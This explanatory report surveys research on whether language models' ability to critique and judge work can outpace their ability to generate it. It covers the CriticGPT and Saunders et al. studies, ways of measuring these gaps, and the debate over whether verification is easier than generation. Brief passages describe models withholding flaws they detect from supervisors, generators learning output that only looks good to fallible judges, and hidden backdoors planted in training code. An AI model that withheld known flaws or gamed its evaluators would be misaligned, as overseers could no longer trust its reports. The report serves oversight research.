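# Critique and generation in language models: can the skill of finding flaws be developed first?

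## What do generation, discrimination and critique mean, and why would critique come first?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and can then produce their own, including essays, summaries, proofs and computer programs (generation). They can also judge a piece of work (discrimination) and explain in words what is wrong with it (critique). Some researchers argue that developers should improve critique ahead of generation, so that people have help catching bad AI work before it becomes too difficult or too plentiful to check unaided. Whether that is possible, and whether it would make anyone safer, depends on how closely the three abilities are linked.

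A small programming task shows the difference between generation, discrimination and critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". The model's answer checks whether the file's path starts with the characters "/safedir". The function correctly opens "/safedir/report.txt" and refuses "/home/anna/diary.txt", but it also opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which is in a different directory whose path starts with the same characters.

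The generator is the model that writes the function. A discriminator receives the task and the function and returns a score or a label, such as "flawed", without saying why. A critic receives the same material and writes a critique that describes a specific flaw, such as that a similarly named directory would pass the check. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT, whose critique of this function identified that flaw. It added that symbolic links, which are entries that point to a file somewhere else, could also defeat the check, and it recommended a library function that compares paths directory by directory. A critique can identify a flaw correctly and still recommend an incomplete fix. Here, the library function solves the problem of similar names but does not by itself solve the problem of links, because it compares names and never follows a link.

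Generator, discriminator and critic are roles, and one model can play all of them. In self-critique, a model criticises its own answer. In refinement, it rewrites an answer after seeing it again, with or without a critique. A verifier is a discriminator that decides whether an answer is correct, often after reasoning about it in text.

Being good in one role does not guarantee being good in another. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), also from OpenAI, gives some examples from human life. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. Saying what is wrong with a bad plot is easier than writing a good one. But someone may know how to smile for a camera and be unable to say why another person's smile looks false. The paper proposes a way to measure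 such gaps in language models.

### How models learn, and who does the checking

Training has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, pre-training, as feeding a model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models to write critiques, using data that included more than 15,000 critiques of summaries that hired labellers had written for the model to imitate.

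Imitation requires somebody to produce a good example first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people only have to rate or compare the model's outputs. A second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training shifts the generator towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method works because people usually find it quicker and easier to judge an answer than to write an ideal one, but it is limited by how well they judge. A labeller who misses the problem with "/safedir_old" will rate the function highly, and training will then encourage more functions like it. McAleese and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the method. Saunders and colleagues warn that if evaluators do not check carefully, the generator may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

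For some tasks, developers can grade a model's outputs without a human judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which grades outputs with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test that checks that the function refuses a request for "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" would catch the faulty function, but somebody has to think of that test, and without it the function may pass all the others. Other tasks have no such automatic check. Ye and Benton's examples of these "fuzzy" tasks are diplomacy, moral philosophy and alignment research, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend.

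A judge can also improve the output without further training. In best-of-N, the generator produces N answers to the same task, and the user keeps the one that a discriminator or critic rates highest. If a model writes ten versions of the file-access function and at least one compares directories properly, a good discriminator will pick one that does.

Precision and recall measure how good a critic is. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If a program has four flaws and a critic reports ten, of which three are real, the critic's precision is 30% and its recall is 75%. A critic can raise its recall just by reporting more flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial or invented bugs.

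The right balance between precision and recall depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI, give a rough formula for this in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The value of reporting a finding is the probability that it is correct times the benefit if it is, minus the effort of a person checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. They accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, reasoning that developers will bypass a noisy tool. For automatic checks during training, they argue that catching as many mistakes as possible matters more, and that some over-sensitivity is acceptable.

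### More work than people can read

Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI work they could not reliably check alone. The work may be too difficult, such as a proof in a field where the reader is no expert, or there may be too much of it. Early writing on the subject mostly dealt with difficulty, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output passes beyond what experts can understand. They cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure how carefully people read the code. However, Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its models write it.

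Evidence from ordinary software work also supports this. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The developers reported that AI-assisted writing had made reviewing more burdensome, partly because there were more and larger changes to review. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

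In that survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up. This suggests that giving people an AI reviewer is not enough to solve the problem, but the result is only a correlation. Perhaps developers with the heaviest loads are more likely to use AI review, in which case the tool could be helping them without the survey showing it.

### Why a critique and not just a verdict

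People with too much to check could train a discriminator to sort the good work from the bad, but a bare verdict gives them nothing to verify. If the model only labels the file-access function "flawed", the supervisor must either hunt for the flaw or take the model's word for it. A critique would say that "/safedir_old" would pass, which the supervisor can test in a minute. Saunders and colleagues argue for critique on the grounds that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

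They also make a second argument, which, unlike the first, does not depend on saving time.

If a security hole is common but no labeller has heard of it, labellers will mark code containing it as good, and a discriminator trained on their labels will do the same. A critic might still point out the hole, because people can recognise a problem when they see it even if they would never have found it themselves. In the file-access case, a labeller who has never thought about path prefixes can still see that the wrong file has opened.

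Saunders and colleagues also draw an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. If people train a model by showing it answers, it learns only tasks that people can do. If people grade its answers, it can learn tasks whose answers people can check but could not have found (roughly the class of problems called NP). If people only have to judge critiques, it can learn a still wider class of tasks, in which a good answer is one that no valid critique defeats. The analogy assumes the model has unlimited computing power, so its critic finds a flaw whenever there is one. Real critics miss some flaws, and it takes experiments to find out how many.

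Letting critique fall behind generation is also dangerous. If a model can write good answers but cannot always explain why a worse answer is worse, people who rely on its critiques will sometimes reward the worse answer, and training will favour work that merely looks good. Saunders and colleagues conclude that developers should develop critique at least as far as generation, though they label this part of their discussion "highly speculative".

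### Critique first, as a case of differential development

The idea of choosing which abilities to advance first is older than language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies are very hard to enforce completely, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. *Differential progress*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the idea from technologies to progress of any kind, which could include a skill such as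 critique.

Critique is a natural candidate because it exposes faults in what other AI systems produce, and so seems to belong with the sensors and vaccines. The proposal is that, at any given level of generation ability, developers should make critique better than it would otherwise have been. "First" doesn't mean that a critic arrives before any generator, since a model that knows nothing about code can hardly criticise it. The proposal would reduce risk only if three conditions hold.

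1. Developers can raise critique separately from generation. The two roles often belong to one model. Trębacz and colleagues say this of OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer, and expect the underlying intelligence of both to increase in parallel. If critique improves only when the whole model improves, there is no way to put it first.

2. Better critique helps people oversee AI. Finding more flaws is not quite the same thing, because a critic can also invent flaws, and people can come to treat its silence as a guarantee. The direct test would be to train one model with human judges who have a critic's help and another with judges who do not, and then compare the two models. McAleese and colleagues describe this experiment as the ideal one, but considered it too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

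3. The gain to oversight exceeds the gain to generation. The sentence that alerts a reviewer to "/safedir_old" also tells a generator what to rewrite, and best-of-N turns a better judge into better output. Bostrom regarded developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, with an exception for those made by responsible countries. By the same reasoning, a critic that strengthens generators as much as it strengthens their supervisors would leave the balance where it was. Comparing the two gains is awkward, since bugs caught by a reviewer and tasks solved by a generator have no common unit.

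## How are the gaps between these abilities measured?

Critique and generation have no common unit of measurement, so Saunders and colleagues give the discriminator and the critic the same task of choosing between the generator's answers. If the chosen answers are better than the generator's average answer, the difference measures how useful the choosing was, in the unit already used to score the generator.

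### One scale for three abilities

The method gives each ability a score on the same set of questions:

- G is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
- D is the average quality of the answer that the discriminator picks from N answers to the same question (best-of-N).
- C is the average quality of the answer picked from N by means of critiques. The critic writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe valid critique wins.

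The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C. A positive CD gap means the discriminator picks better answers than the critic and the person checking its critiques do.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do all three tasks, answering, labelling and criticising, so that if it could recognise a mistake in one role, it should in principle be able to use that knowledge in the others. When the model acted as discriminator, they asked it whether there was anything to criticise in an answer and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score.

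A generator's accuracy and a discriminator's are not directly comparable. If a generator answers 60% of questions correctly and a discriminator labels 75% of answers correctly, the 15-point difference is hard to interpret, because a coin toss would label half the answers correctly, while a random guess at an open question is almost always wrong. The discriminator's accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. In this study, labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the best model's. A discriminator that called every summary flawed would therefore be over 85% accurate on the weakest model's summaries and under 70% accurate on the best model's.

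One fix is to subtract the score that blind guessing would achieve. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) do this for factual questions. If one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a verifier gets no credit until its accuracy passes 90%. They also point out that the choice of wrong answers matters, since "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. In best-of-N, the wrong answers come from the generator itself, so the verifier is tested on the kind of mistake that a supervisor of that generator would have to catch.

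Subtracting the guessing rate doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between questions. A discriminator might learn to give low scores to every answer to a hard question. It would often be right, but it wouldn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Best-of-N avoids this problem because all the candidates answer the same question.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured a verifier of software fixes by its AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 when mixing answers from different tasks and 0.75 when comparing only answers to the same task. So about a seventh of the verifier's apparent skill above chance came from telling tasks apart.

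### A worked example with two answers

Saunders and colleagues mostly used N = 2, and this case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the generator is right with probability p each time, independently. Both answers are right with probability p², and then any choice is fine. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then no choice helps. The remaining pairs are mixed, with probability 2p(1 − p). If the selector picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability q, the accuracy after selection is

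p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

With p = 0.6, both answers are right 36% of the time, and the pair is mixed, with one right and one wrong, 48% of the time. Suppose the discriminator resolves 75% of the mixed pairs correctly, and the critic and its checker together resolve 65%.

| Selector | q | Accuracy | Gain over G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (same as G) | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Critic | 0.65 | 0.672 | 0.072 |
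| Discriminator | 0.75 | 0.720 | 0.120 |
| Perfect selector | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.240 |

The GD gap is 0.12, the GC gap is 0.072 and the CD gap is 0.048. These gaps are best compared with 0.24, the most a perfect selector could gain, rather than with the full difference between 0.6 and 1, because 16% of the pairs contain no right answer to pick.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024), which analyses knockout tournaments between answers, rearranges the same expression as p + (2q − 1)(p − p²), so the gain is (2q − 1) × p(1 − p). The factor 2q − 1 depends on the selector's skill, and p(1 − p) depends on how often the generator produces a mixed pair. If the generator improves to p = 0.9 and the discriminator still resolves 75% of mixed pairs, the GD gap falls from 0.12 to 0.045, so a shrinking gap does not necessarily mean that the discriminator has got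 worse.

The formula applies to one question at a time, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Suppose that the generator always gets half the questions right and gets the other half right 20% of the time. Its average is still 0.6, but only the hard half now produces mixed pairs, so the same discriminator gains 0.04 instead of 0.12. Iyengar reports such uneven difficulty for one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. It would therefore be risky to conclude from a gap of 0.12 on one benchmark and 0.04 on another that the discriminator is three times as good on the first.

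Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so Saunders and colleagues measured their quality in several ways. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, marked whether they had any flaw, and compared pairs directly. The comparisons give a win rate against the generator's ordinary output. G is 50% by construction, and D and C can reach at most 75% when N is 2, because half the time the ordinary output is the same answer that was picked, which counts as a tie. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so the discriminator in the example would have a win rate of 56%. That is half of the improvement a perfect selector could make, even though it is only slightly above chance.

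### What the gaps turned out to be

Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps in five models that differed in capability. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They also used four synthetic tasks in which a program, called an "oracle", could judge both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to identify | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
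| Summarising one aspect of a passage | Any flaw, in free text | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true/false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses | A clause that the values do not satisfy | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: reading-comprehension questions | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it | Negative |
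| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |

The main text lists only addition and reading comprehension as negative, and an appendix adds alphabetical order.

The GD and GC gaps were positive throughout, except where a model could not do the task at all. Such a model produces hardly any mixed pairs, so selection can gain almost nothing. Either gap would be clearly negative only if selection were worse than choosing at random. The positive GC gaps matter for the case for critique because choosing by critique was better than not choosing even on summarization and 3-SAT, where critique did worse than discrimination.

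On summarization the CD gap was roughly the same for small and large models, so critique was not visibly catching up with discrimination. Critique may still have improved with size, since both the GD and the GC gaps may have grown slightly and larger models did better in the paper's separate tests of self-critique. On most of the synthetic tasks the CD gap may have been shrinking with size. The trend was the opposite on reading comprehension, where critique was already close to the best possible performance. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was not clear whether the CD gap could be closed in general.

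Larger values of N test the selector more severely. With summaries, selecting by critique worked better with four answers than with two, but possibly worse with eight than with four, though the results were noisy. One plausible reason is that a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer whose flaw the critic misses, and selection by critique favours such answers. A good result at N = 2 is therefore weak evidence that a critic could still find flaws in the answers of a generator trained extensively against it.

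The summarization results also depend on human labellers as the final judges of quality, and the paper's experiment in assisting them showed that they miss flaws. Random misses would mainly add noise, but systematic misses would be worse because the discriminator also learned from labels these labellers supplied. It may have learned to miss the same flaws and received a higher D for agreeing with them.

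### How a person checking critiques can push the CD gap below zero

A model can score higher at pointing out a flaw than at telling whether there is one, because the definition of C gives the critic a helper that the discriminator doesn't have.

The sum of 505,579 and 900,050 is 1,405,629. Suppose the generator gives this answer once and 1,505,629 once, and the critic writes the same critique of both, that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The checker rejects the critique of the correct answer, because the digit is already 4, and accepts the critique of the wrong answer, where the digit is 5. The method therefore picks the right answer, although the critic treated the two answers identically. To pick it, a discriminator would have to give the two answers different scores on its own.

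Saunders and colleagues made the critic critique every answer, including perfect ones, so it could "try out" critiques it had little confidence in. They describe this as a small search against the ground truth.

The checker's errors can change the sign of the CD gap even when the critic writes the same critiques. Let v be the probability that the checker accepts the critique of a wrong answer, and w the probability that it accepts the critique of a right one. Ignoring severity, suppose a coin flip decides when the checker accepts both critiques or neither. The critic and checker together then pick the right answer from a mixed pair with probability q = (1 + v − w)/2. If the critic finds a real flaw in 60% of wrong answers and the checker judges every critique correctly, q is 0.8. At p = 0.6 this gives an accuracy of 0.744, against 0.72 for the discriminator from the worked example, so the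 CD gap is −0.024. If the checker instead accepts 30% of the critiques of right answers, q drops to 0.65 and the CD gap returns to +0.048.

So C partly measures how easy critiques are to check. This is fine for oversight, because in practice a person would check them, and Saunders and colleagues call the search effect a genuine advantage of keeping a human in the loop. They expect the effect to be small for larger models. But it makes the CD gap less useful for finding out what the model itself can tell.

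To remove the human's contribution, they defined a variant of C that scores an answer by the model's prediction of whether a person would find its critique helpful. The variant did about as well as ordinary C on summarization. They suspected that it would fall below D on the three tasks with negative gaps, but did not test this. Even without a human, critique could outperform discrimination, because writing a critique lets the model reason before it judges, and sampling many critiques uses more computation than producing one score. A fair comparison would have to state how much computation each method was allowed.

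### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A positive CD gap is more worrying. When the discriminator gives a summary a bad score and the critic cannot produce a valid, serious criticism of it, the supervisor again has to trust the model's judgment without an explanation. OpenAI's research summary *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interprets the gap as a sign that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The size of the gap doesn't show which of the two is happening. A model that can't put a flaw into words might learn to do so from better training data, whereas a model that can but doesn't is withholding information from its supervisor.

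The gap may also have a more ordinary explanation. In the basic method, the critic writes one critique per answer, which may point out a trivial flaw in a summary that also has a serious one. Saunders and colleagues tested this by sampling eight critiques per summary and using the one the model rated most helpful. This improved selection, and letting a person see all eight improved it further. Selection still seemed worse than with the discriminator, so the chance of drawing a poor critique explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

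Alternatively, the discriminator might score well without detecting any flaw. For example, it might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. Saunders and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks. This possibility would not explain the positive gap on 3-SAT, where no labeller wrote the answers and a program judged everything.

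One further piece of evidence does not rely on labellers to find the flaws. Labellers had written pairs of summaries, one honest and one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, so the better one was known in advance. The largest model tried to pick the honest summary in two ways. In the first, it scored each summary directly, as a discriminator. In the second, it wrote critiques of each summary and used its own helpfulness score for the best critique. Writing more critiques made the second method more accurate, but it never matched direct scoring and seemed to level off below it. This is fairly good evidence that the gap on summaries is real, although the helpfulness score may have been higher for nit-picking than for serious criticism. The evidence also comes from 2022 models that had learned to criticise only by imitating people, so little can be inferred from it about the size of the gap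 in models trained by reinforcement learning.

### The generation–verification gap

Measuring C takes a lot of human work. Much later research leaves critique out and measures only how far a verifier can improve a generator's output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the definition that this report's later comparisons rest on. Let J(f) be the average quality of answers from a generator f. A verifier g scores the answers, and a rule turns each score into a weight, so that answers with good scores count for more. The generation–verification gap is

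gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g) − J(f).

The simplest rule keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. The gap is then the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and verified each one once. When the same model generates and verifies the answers, the gap measures how much the model could gain from filtering its own work.

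The generation–verification gap is close to the GD gap, except that it uses a filter or a weighting instead of a choice among N, and it has no counterpart to C. A model could have a large generation–verification gap and still be unable to name a single flaw, so evidence about this gap applies only indirectly to critique.

Song and colleagues calculate the gap before any retraining, because improvement after training can include gains that don't come from verification. They found that some models improved by more than the gap after training on their own filtered answers, and traced the excess to the models learning the answer format that the benchmark required.

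They also define a relative gap, because a generator that is already 99% accurate cannot have a gap above 0.01, however good its verifier is. The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question, then averages the results. For right-or-wrong answers, the largest possible improvement is the generator's error rate on the question.

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability a = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability b = 0.3, and the generator is right with probability p = 0.6. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 81.8% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between this accuracy and the generator's own is 0.218, and dividing by the original error rate of 0.4 gives a relative gap of 0.545. If the generator improves to p = 0.9, the verifier accepts 81 right answers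 and 3 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 96.4%. The gap falls to 0.064, while the relative gap rises to 0.643.

| Generator accuracy p | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.167 |
| 0.30 | 0.563 | 0.263 | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | 0.818 | 0.218 | 0.545 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.064 | 0.643 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.664 |

When p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the verifier stays the same, the gap falls but the relative gap rises. The gap falls because there are fewer errors to remove. The relative gap is the share of the original error rate that filtering removes. It rises because the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers at any p, but accepts more answers overall when the generator is better.

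Filtering does, however, multiply the odds that an answer is right by the same factor, a/b, whatever the value of p. Here a/b is 3, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 when p is 0.6 and from 9 to 27 when p is 0.9.

Song and colleagues found that, with some ways of verifying, the relative gap rises with the computation spent on pre-training. Part of such a rise could come from the generator being right more often, even if verification did not improve. However, a better generator's errors also tend to be harder to spot, which would raise b, the rate at which wrong answers are accepted, and push the relative gap down. Separating these effects requires the acceptance rates themselves, not just the gap or the relative gap.

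Real verifiers can have acceptance rates like these. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems, so a was about 0.84 and b about 0.34. It also cites a much stricter reward model, which accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The two tests used different answers, so the numbers do not show which model is better. If both sets of rates applied to a generator with p = 0.6, the lenient verifier would label slightly more answers correctly (77% against 76%) but produce half the gap (0.19 against 0.38). The strict one would produce the larger gap because almost all the answers it accepted would be right, even though it would reject many right ones.

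Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, make the same point from experiments with 37 models. They define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy, the same calculation as in the example above. To test whether it predicts improvement, they paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers and let each generator try up to ten times, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. Verifier gain tracked the actual improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three. The verifier's accuracy did not reliably predict how much it could help.

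The number of attempts matters because the gap describes what happens when the user can keep sampling until an answer passes. Iyengar gives the formula for a limited number of attempts, assuming that the final answer is chosen at random from the accepted ones and that having no accepted answer counts as a failure. With the verifier from the example and p = 0.6, two attempts give an accuracy of 0.724 and five give 0.814. More attempts add almost nothing, because the ceiling is 0.818. A hundred attempts would almost certainly include a right answer, but the verifier would still accept the same proportion of wrong ones.

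Averaging over questions can change these results a good deal. The earlier generator always gets half the questions right and gets the rest right 20% of the time. Pooling all its accepted answers gives an accuracy of 81.8%, as before, but most of those answers are to the easy questions. If each question counts equally, as in Song and colleagues' definition, the accuracy after filtering is 71.4%, and the gap falls from 0.218 to 0.114.

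The relative gap is even more sensitive to this, because its denominator is tiny for questions the generator nearly always gets right. Song and colleagues report that, on small sudoku puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a gap of 0.04 percentage points and a relative gap of −0.61%, both close to zero but with opposite signs.

The measured gap also depends on how the model is asked for a verdict. For one small model, Qwen-2 1.5B, Song and colleagues measured a gap of 5.27 points when they used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". The gap was 2.78 points when the model reasoned in text and gave a score out of ten, and 1.26 points when it reasoned and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Keeping only the answers that passed both of the first two tests raised the gap to 7.68 points. A small gap may therefore only mean that nobody has found a good way to ask for the verdict.

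The term "generation–verification gap" can mislead because papers use it for different quantities. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples, minus the share for which the verifier picks a right one. This is the accuracy that selection has failed to gain, whereas Song and colleagues measure the accuracy it has gained. In the two-answer example, at least one answer is right 84% of the time. Replacing the selector that scored 0.672 with the one that scored 0.72 would widen Song and colleagues' gap from 0.072 to 0.12 and narrow the other gap from 0.168 to 0.12.

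## Is judging an answer easier for a language model than producing it?

A positive gap on one benchmark doesn't show that judging is easier in general, or that a gap will appear on another task. People who expect a gap usually believe more broadly that checking is easier than doing. The most precise version of that belief comes from complexity theory.

### Checking a solution and finding one

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a solution is a set of values that meets at least one condition in every clause. A computer can check a proposed solution by looking up at most three values per clause. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, that is at most 600 look-ups. Finding a solution by trying every combination could take 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about a thousand trillion.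 Cleverer methods skip most of the combinations, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every 3-SAT problem as the number of variables grows.

NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast method solves every 3-SAT problem, and checking a solution is easier than finding one.

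This result has limited relevance to language models because it concerns worst cases. Any fast method must fail on some formulas, but those may not be formulas that anyone cares about. A formula with only 100 clauses on the same 50 variables usually has so many solutions that a simple search finds one almost immediately.

The theory also assumes a checker that reads every clause without error, whereas a language model judges by learned patterns. Suppose a model misreads one satisfied clause in a hundred as unsatisfied, at random. It will read all 200 clauses of a perfect solution correctly only 13% of the time, so it will usually reject that solution. A model can avoid this problem by writing and running a small checking program, but then the program does the judging. The models in Saunders and colleagues' 3-SAT task, where critique did worse than discrimination, had to read the clauses themselves.

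Finally, the quick check works in only one direction. A satisfying set of values proves that a formula has a solution, but no known kind of short proof works for every formula that has no solution. Similarly, a critic can prove that an answer is flawed by finding one flaw, but showing that it has no flaws means ruling them out everywhere they could be.

### Leike and Wei against Wentworth

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that judging is easier than producing far beyond formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend much less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, and Leike thinks they would not bother if the assessments were worthless.

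His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, only modestly above the 62.5% expected if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Both committees can also miss the same flaw, so agreement doesn't show that they were right. Still, the reviewers got some real information for about a hundredth of the effort of writing a paper.

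In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) applied the principle to critics, arguing, as Saunders and colleagues do, that a bug is easier to confirm than to find. This claim is about a person who already has a good critique, and it seems clearly right. It leaves open whether a model can find the bug more easily than it could have written the code without the bug.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it depends on the task. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet would take years even though anyone can invent one in seconds.

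Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or test cases. He proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In his sense, a task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, and when a check is fast, can run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank solutions by how good they are. If he is right, generators will improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to judge, so a judge's lead on those tasks may not last long.

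John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that judging is easier rests on a biased sample of problems. In his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that problems in NP have easily verified solutions by definition, so the ease of verification there is not very informative. His counterexample is writing a program that halts (eventually stops). Anybody can do this in one line, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

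Several commenters objected that the two halves of this example deal with different programs, because the writer can choose an easy program while the judge has to cope with any program. In practice, a judge can send back whatever she can't follow and ask for a program that obviously halts, or for a proof to go with it. This seems a good answer as long as the writer is trying to be understood. The counter-argument in the discussion was that verification becomes hard against an adversary, who may be searching for an input that fools the judge. Training against a fallible judge can have the same effect, even if the AI has no hostile intentions.

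The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their titles. Leike accepts that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate. His example is code that plants a hidden weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. He also suggests that if a reviewer can't safely run suspect code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

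They disagree more about how good the judging has to be. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Another replied that nobody could write papers either if a single error were fatal, and that a decent chance of catching a problem is enough to make delegating work to AI worthwhile. A decent chance of catching each bug is very valuable in ordinary software, but much less so where one missed flaw could be catastrophic.

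The value of critique depends most on whether people can confirm every flaw once a critic has pointed it out. One commenter looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained. The objection was that people wouldn't notice the hardest cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. But researchers can at least look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and a critic can prove that a security hole is real by carrying out the attack. Critique therefore looks promising as a way of showing that work is bad, but it helps much less with showing that work is good.

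### Experiments that compare the two abilities

An early and influential experiment suggested that language models reverse the human pattern, in which judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues compared models with people on generating text and images and on tests of understanding, such as picking the right output from several. Models often matched or beat people at generating but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. West and colleagues proposed that models learn to imitate expert work directly, without first acquiring the understanding a person would need to produce it.

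However, a model can be worse than people at judging and still be better at judging than at generating. Suppose people score 60 at generating and 95 at judging, while a model scores 70 and 85. The model generates better than people and judges worse, but its judging score is still higher than its generating score.

In a paper for the 2025 conference of the AI association AAAI, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared judging and generating in models alone, without people. The models they tested were not reliably better at choosing among answers they had already generated than at generating an answer in the first place.

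Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, examined 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation between how well a model answers questions and how well it judges answers. They attribute this mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the particular response being judged. Their remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and use its own answer as a reference. This may well make judging more consistent, but judging this way can't be easier than answering, because the judge has to answer the question first.

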